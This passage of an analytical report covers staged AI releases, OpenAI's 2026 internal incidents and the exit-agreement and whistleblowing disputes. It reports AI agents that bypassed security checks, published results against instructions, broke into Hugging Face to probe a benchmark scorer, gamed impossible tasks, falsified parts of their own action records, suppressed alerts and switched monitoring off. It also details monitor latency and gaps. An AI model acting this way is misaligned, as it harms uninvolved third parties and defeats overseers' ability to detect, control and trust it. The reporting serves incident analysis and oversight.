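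The same article reported that users of Claude Security, a product based on one of Anthropic's public models, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that rate, fixing 10,000 flaws would take about 14 weeks. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different software and people still have to install each patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later offer of $35 million in credits to groups helping open-source maintainers.

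The partners' experience also shows how a developer can learn from a release without exposing the public to it. Anthropic worked with a few dozen organisations, discovered that patching was the bottleneck, and changed its support for them accordingly. These users were accountable to Anthropic and had good reasons to report problems accurately, whereas many of the people GPT-4o flattered simply pressed the thumbs-up button.

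A limited release to partners using Mythos with its cyber safeguards lifted could not test how well those safeguards would hold up in public. Anthropic had foreseen this in April and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. OpenAI had similarly used smaller versions of GPT-2 to judge the risks of the full model.

### The objections

Selective access gives some organisations an advantage over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but only about 200 organisations had them in June, at most one in 1,000 of those in need. The disparity is less serious than that ratio suggests, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes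 a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But those updates don't fix flaws in a hospital's own custom software. The October tiers have addressed part of the objection to selective access.

Another complaint is that claims of danger are good advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, whose abilities the company promoted while keeping the model from the public. Anthropic did benefit from the attention, and it was selling access to the model it warned about. But the evidence of danger was much stronger than in 2019. OpenAI had warned of misuse that it never observed on any scale, whereas Mythos Preview had found flaws that maintainers confirmed and patched. Tests by AISI and other outside groups matter because a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

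A model with fewer users also gets less scrutiny. Anthropic and its partners had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, yet the Amazon bypass led to a government order within three days of general release. Fox Business describes Amazon as one of six companies testing the release. If that is right, a small group of skilled testers found the problem, not the general public, which makes the case weaker evidence for wide access. Selected users are less likely to find other kinds of faults. Security teams looking for bugs, for example, would probably never have noticed that a model flattered lonely people.

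Releasing a model to selected users first is of limited use because competitors catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Developers who publish their weights are the greatest concern because they cannot take a release back. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the gap in general ability at about three months in December.

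If the cybersecurity estimate holds for Mythos Preview, open models would have matched its April abilities in October or November. That interval gives a well-staffed company time to fix a great deal, but it is much tighter for volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to maintainers before it publishes the details, so a flaw it reported in mid-June could still have been unpatched in late October without anyone missing a deadline.

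## OpenAI's unreleased models in 2026: internal use as a test

A developer's own staff are the smallest group that can try a new model on real work. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described a successful case of this, in which staff found serious faults in a model before any customer used it. The next day the company announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI had never planned to release the main model involved.

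### The long-running model

OpenAI built the model in the first case to work unattended for very long periods. In May the company had announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring, it often kept looking for a way past technical restrictions, whereas earlier models usually gave up and reported back.

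In one internal test, the model had to find ways to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. Contest entrants are instructed to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour getting past the barrier that blocked outside access, then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

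On another occasion, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check stopped it, it bypassed the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions was no longer enough, because every step could look acceptable while the sequence as a whole produced a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company paused access to the model and created new tests based on the failures. It found that the model tended to forget its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them. A new monitor reviewed the whole task and could pause the work until the user had looked at it.

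OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That looks too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out. Still, OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

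OpenAI sees the episode as support for iterative deployment. It argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a developer has to watch a model doing real work. OpenAI says the developer should start with few users, keep the ability to stop the model, and use each failure to improve its tests before giving more people access.

This is a better argument than the one for launching ChatGPT to everyone, but it supports starting small rather than releasing early, because OpenAI learned what it needed without outside users. The episode also weakens Kevin Scott's claim that some behaviour is "impossible to discover in the lab", since OpenAI exposed such behaviour by giving the model long tasks inside the company. However, staff who use a model for mathematics and code will miss faults that appear in other kinds of use. The GitHub submission also shows that internal use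 can have effects outside the company that the developer cannot reverse.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse so that it could see the most they could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

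OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol, which went on general release that week, played a smaller part.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had found a way to communicate. Over about five days, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They divided up the work, and one agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

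METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

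Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and joined it anyway. One agent stopped over this concern, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part. METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. This is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on such records after an accident.

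eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* gives OpenAI's count of about 17,600 hostile actions during the intrusion. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face reported that they had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage could have been much worse, because the agents had obtained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face and its customers had no part in the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it.

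### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of the problem more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage caused by agents; the repairs happen to erase the message board |
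| 8 July | With hacking tests running again, agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; by now agents control one of its own research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

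The staff who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen in May, or at least did not understand its significance. They fixed the technical weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

The company also had safeguards that would have helped. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had intentionally left off the protections developed for the long-running model because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. This reasoning is sound for refusals, because a developer needs to know what an attacker could do after getting round a model's restrictions, and testing a model that refuses every task reveals very little about that.

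Leaving the monitors off is much harder to justify. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't make the agent worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have measured the same ability with monitors on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may somewhat overstate how well monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve their ability to recognise this behaviour. Even so, a day's warning would have been enough to stop the tests.

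In another comparison after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The company had protected its customers far better than bystanders to its experiments. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower. Rules about safeguards before deployment offered little protection from a research model that OpenAI never intended to deploy.

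### What outsiders learned, and how

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, and announced it three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI disclosed its role only a day after it made the connection. But it did not describe the message board until a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026), and it published a 37-page technical report three weeks later.

In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR improved on this account by studying about 1,300 transcripts and the messages on the board, and concluded that the models were mostly trying to understand the scorer. Hiding the answer keys more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

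OpenAI set the terms of this investigation. Three researchers worked at its offices for a total of six days, reading a very large amount of material with the help of AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' private reasoning. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

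The largest gap was in the scope of METR's study. OpenAI asked METR to study events between 26 June and 13 July, leaving out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair. METR could therefore establish what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of what the company knew in May and why nobody acted on it.

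A lawsuit may produce another. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. His office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. According to Xinhua, the suit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

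If that is accurate, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been less serious, closer to the unwanted GitHub submission than to the attack on Hugging Face, and the two counts may use different definitions. Outsiders could not judge this because they did not know the other incidents had happened.

California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Nobody could have predicted the particular flaws the agents would find, but by July OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might reach the internet without permission, because one of its teams had already seen it happen.

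OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the reports it published and the safeguards it has added. Its competitors may well have similar problems. That would be a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive.

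California is relying on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a claim against conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. It wants a court to order changes and to take any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. The unfair-practices law also allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might use another measure, such as the number of customers misled, and reach a far higher total. The orders probably matter more than the penalties because they could govern what OpenAI does before a release.

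Other states have also pressed the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July. This is an understandable mistake, since most public discussion of AI safety assumes that the danger to outsiders begins with a release.

### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running any research task that involved executing code or using tools with access to the internet. It reviewed each task before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had been increasing during this kind of training. It postponed its largest planned run while it looked for evidence from smaller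 runs that the models behaved as intended.

Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

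By 18 August OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at Sol's level or above used tools. Before July it had concentrated its monitoring on training runs and on agents doing internal coding, which it considered the riskiest uses. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful monitors. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. A company of OpenAI's size can supply that much, but a research team under pressure could be tempted to save computing by leaving some work unmonitored.

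Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to either confirm a false alarm or pause the work. Software can do a lot in that combined hour. Accounts of the July intrusion's length range from two and a half days, in California's complaint, to five days, in Hugging Face's account. Those figures imply that the agents took an average of about 150 to 300 hostile actions an hour.

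The monitors depend heavily on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it, according to Fortune. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off. California cited this finding in its complaint, according to Boone.

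Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later Anthropic had also paused some training, after its own agents were involved in hacking incidents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another failure. In September, a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access, which the model used. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company disclosed the pause at the end of September and announced on 23 October that training had resumed with internet access barred.

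The September pause came with proposals for how any developer should approve a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power must make before they operate something dangerous. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make as rigorous an argument for AI.

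Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Accidents would also count against the managers in charge of training in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. These rules directly address what went wrong in May and July, since the response to a warning would no longer depend on one team passing it on. But everyone with a veto would still work for OpenAI, and using it would delay the company's schedule.

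OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, calls for containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before and during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have access. Training now takes place offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At the July pace, agents would take one to three hostile actions in that time.

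This is a big improvement on an hour, but a bigger failure in July was that OpenAI recognized the problem late. The agents had a working message board for eleven days before OpenAI's alert, and the company had missed the significance of similar activity for weeks before that. A ban on internet access is not new protection by itself, because the July tests were supposed to be offline too. The automatic stop is more valuable because it is meant for the times when the ban fails.

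The pauses also did little to slow releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses, and although it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, it had released version 6.2 by mid-November. A training pause mainly affects the models a company will sell later, so customers may never notice it. This makes a pause easier for a developer to accept than withdrawing a product, and harder for outsiders to verify.

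### Should the strongest models stay inside?

Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now doubt that their companies can safely release their best models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some favour keeping future frontier models for internal use only, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

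There is a serious case for keeping such models internal. Among millions of users, some will try to misuse a model, and a developer can watch its own staff much more closely. The public could still benefit from what the models produce. If an unreleased model helped prove a theorem, for example, other people could check the proof without access to the model. This works less well for results that are harder to check, such as a large computer program or advice on a business decision.

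Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to give security more time, and said it might slow down or hold back again even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

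The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that Anthropic is right. The main model responsible was internal, and OpenAI was running it with fewer protections than its customers' models had. A company that stopped selling its best models would presumably still use them for research, and the models would have access to valuable computers and possibly to the training of their successors. The company would also lose a commercial reason to build good safeguards. The protections that worked so well in OpenAI's later ExploitGym comparison were developed for a product it needed to sell.

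Keeping models internal would also make them harder for outsiders to scrutinize. A release normally brings a system card, some outside testing and many users who can complain. An internal model need not have any of these, and the public may not know it exists. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. That would undermine one of the main safeguards OpenAI adopted in August, but nobody outside the company can check how often it happens. Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and those executives are almost the only people who can decide how to use a model that stays internal.

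Public use would be a poor way to find this kind of fault, however. It exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days and with limited harm to most users, but nobody should want to discover this way that a model's agents will attack other companies. Losing the documents and outside tests that accompany a release matters more than losing public use, and a developer can provide both without releasing the model.

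According to The Decoder, METR says that after a serious incident, outside investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR received some of this access in July, by invitation and after the harm had occurred. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer, could have this access during a model's training, when a warning like the one in May could still stop a test.

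## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

A developer's staff are often the only people who can tell outsiders what it knew before a release. The public learned about GPT-4o's single week of safety testing because people who knew about the launch spoke anonymously to the Washington Post. Speaking openly was much riskier, because until May 2024 people leaving OpenAI could lose most of what they had earned there if they refused to give up the right to criticise it.

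### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Employees in Silicon Valley usually assume that a company cannot take back vested equity, just as it cannot take back salary it has already paid.

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. People who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to the Vox passage that Willison quotes. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the agreements back to at least 2017 and says that anyone who signed became personally liable, without limit, for later harm to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

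Vox then obtained company documents showing how OpenAI applied the pressure. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign or lose their equity, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When an employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. Being shut out would make the equity almost useless to its owner, but OpenAI could still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity.

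The secrecy clause also misled people outside the company. If a former safety researcher said nothing about OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether the researcher was satisfied or had signed the exit agreement.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024 after losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement and so stood to lose equity that TIME valued at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

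Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he was not yet sure what he would say. Others in the discussion doubted that a court would let the company carry out its threat to his equity. They may have been right, but few people would risk most of their family's money on that with only a week to decide.

After refusing to sign, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined. But if he had signed, he could hardly have spoken publicly about Microsoft's test of Bing in India, and Microsoft might never have withdrawn its false denial.

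### What OpenAI reversed

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

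Vox then found Altman's signature on incorporation documents, dated April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity or block its sale. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then, Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but that is a poor excuse, because the clause put millions of dollars of his employees' pay at risk.

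Within a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork. It also said it would release former employees from their existing non-disparagement agreements, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. It did not release anyone from confidentiality. The company said former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change, but it did not promise that critics would be able to sell.

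Someone citing private information made a related accusation against Anthropic, that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum for a secret promise never to criticise the company. The accuser knew of no threat to vested equity, which is an important difference because a person who turns down such an offer loses only the extra money.

### Altman's return and the Superalignment team

OpenAI's exit agreements became public during a bad year for its safety staff. In November 2023 the board had fired Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes how the board lost its trust in Altman but could not win over the company's managers and staff to his removal. The great majority of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days.

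Equity was one reason OpenAI's staff were loyal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the company's commercial prospects made their equity worth millions. Employees therefore had a financial reason to support fast growth while at OpenAI, and the exit agreements gave them another reason to stay silent after they left.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the board's effort to remove Altman. He and Jan Leike ran the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never kept this promise and repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Another report, carried by OODA Loop, said OpenAI often refused requests for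 even a fraction of that amount.

According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI had never clearly defined what the 20% meant. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing doubled, the team's full allowance would be 10% of the new total. A company can reasonably turn down a research team's requests, but OpenAI had advertised this commitment as evidence that it took the problem seriously, and outsiders could not check whether it was keeping it.

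Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, days after GPT-4o came out. Leike explained his resignation publicly on the same day Vox published its first report. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point", and that safety had lost out to products. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it.

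Later that month, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its leaders. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as having the same task as the team Altman had just dismantled. A committee can review other people's work, but it is not a substitute for a research team that has its own computing budget.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that, by August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within a few months. Kokotajlo was not a neutral observer, and some staff may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer. But the departures left fewer people inside OpenAI who would recognise a serious warning.

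### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo reported that in the spring of 2024, before the resignations, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The other was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team and an ally of Sutskever.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security and, after a serious security incident, shared it with the board. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he then received a formal warning from OpenAI's human resources department. Aschenbrenner said that a lawyer later questioned him about his views on AI and his team's loyalty to the company, and that OpenAI told him explicitly that the memo was a major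 reason for his dismissal. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter calling for the board to resign.

The alleged leak was a document Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI said it contained sensitive information, which he denied. He said staff commonly asked outsiders for feedback in this way and that he had taken precautions. According to NDTV, an OpenAI spokesperson said the concerns he raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal.

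Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about the document and also been glad of a reason to remove someone who had embarrassed its leaders. If the formal warning came when Aschenbrenner says it did, it supports his version, because it shows the company was already unhappy about the memo. The best test of whether OpenAI treated him differently would be to compare the document with others that staff shared without punishment, but nobody outside the company can do that. The most worrying part of his account is that he had taken his concern to the board, which oversees OpenAI's management, rather than to a newspaper.

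### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, and two were from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

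The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to tell governments what they know. They said that without effective regulation, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking out.

Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this problem, in the signatories' view, because it mainly protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. GPT-4o's launch is a good example. No American law required OpenAI to test the model for longer than a week, so an employee who reported the rushed tests would not have been reporting a crime. (California has since passed a law protecting some reports about catastrophic risks.)

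The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained what kind of information each would cover.

| What companies would commit to | Information covered |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | Public information and personal opinions |
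| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
| A culture in which staff can raise concerns openly, including with the public | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other processes have failed | Any confidential information related to a concern |

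The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public. Saunders wanted such a process to send each concern to people inside the company and to an outside organisation at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest would assess it. The outside organisation would keep the details secret, but it could warn the public that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

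### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

OpenAI's contracts may have broken existing law, even if the risks employees wanted to discuss broke no law. A letter of 1 July 2024, written on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers, urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to act on a formal complaint about the company. The SEC enforces rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* explains.

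The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and had made them waive their right to government whistleblower payments. One of them told the Washington Post that the contracts sent the message "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The agreements also appeared to require staff to ask for OpenAI's permission before going to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop anyone from reporting to them.

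Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had allowed it. These records would have been especially useful because they could show whether the company had ever used its contracts to stop a report. A low number of requests would prove little, though, since the agreements could also have deterred employees from asking.

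### Trade secrets, leaks and vetoes

Developers' main objection to stronger whistleblower protection is that it could expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others made this argument when lobbying against laws that contained such protections, according to The Information. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says executives fear that their companies could become unmanageable, or that staff would publish trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing".

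Saunders replies that companies treat almost everything as confidential, while a trade secret is narrower, such as details of how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Most of what outsiders need to know about a release is not a trade secret in this sense. For example, a rival could not build GPT-4o from the fact that OpenAI had tested it for a week. Warnings about a dangerous ability are harder to separate from trade secrets, because a convincing warning may have to explain how the model acquired the ability or how testers got the model to show it.

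The fourth principle is the easiest to abuse because an employee would have to judge whether the company's own process had failed. In one of Saunders's examples, a company promises to respond within 30 days, and an employee who hears nothing goes to a reporter but reveals as little as possible. In another, an employee ignores the process and posts intellectual property on Twitter. Most people would approve of the first employee and condemn the second. A harder case is one in which the company replies on day 29 that it has considered the concern and will release the model anyway. The employee and the company may then disagree about whether the process has failed, and the letter doesn't settle the question.

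Companies also sometimes argue that a whistleblower is just a disgruntled employee or a leaker. Some surely are, and Saunders considered it misuse to attack one's manager in a safety forum. But a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in the Transformer article that they usually go to the press only after raising a problem internally more than once. Giving up money is also evidence of sincerity. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 over the dangers of AI, he left two months before any of his equity vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Still, a sincere person can be wrong about the risk, so outsiders also need evidence they can check. The "Right to Warn" letter contained almost no such evidence about particular models, though its signatories could reply that confidentiality stopped them from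 providing it.

Another worry is that safety staff will treat a right to raise concerns as a right to veto releases. A company does need someone to make the final decision, and careful people will often disagree about whether a model is ready. The four principles would let employees tell other people what they know, but none would give them a vote on a release. A company with good reasons for its decision could defend it. Publicity can put a lot of pressure on a company, but the strongest example of staff overruling OpenAI's formal decision-makers in this period was the mass threat to resign that brought Altman back, and most of the people behind it were not safety staff.

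### Published policies on raising concerns

OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the exit agreements became public. In October OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) banned retaliation and confirmed that staff could report to government agencies. But it treated disagreements about product launches as business matters and referred them to the teams responsible for those decisions, so an employee who thought a launch was rushed could have ended up raising the concern with the people who had decided to launch.

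In January, OpenAI (2026) published a revised 13-page policy that handles safety concerns separately from misconduct. Staff can report gaps in red teaming or launch processes, for example, even if nobody has broken a rule. The Compliance team reviews each concern with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. The review is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

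The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer. AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, but that the policy offered no way to appeal and did not make clear whether staff could enforce the policy's promises in court. Three dismissals in 2026 made such promises more pressing.

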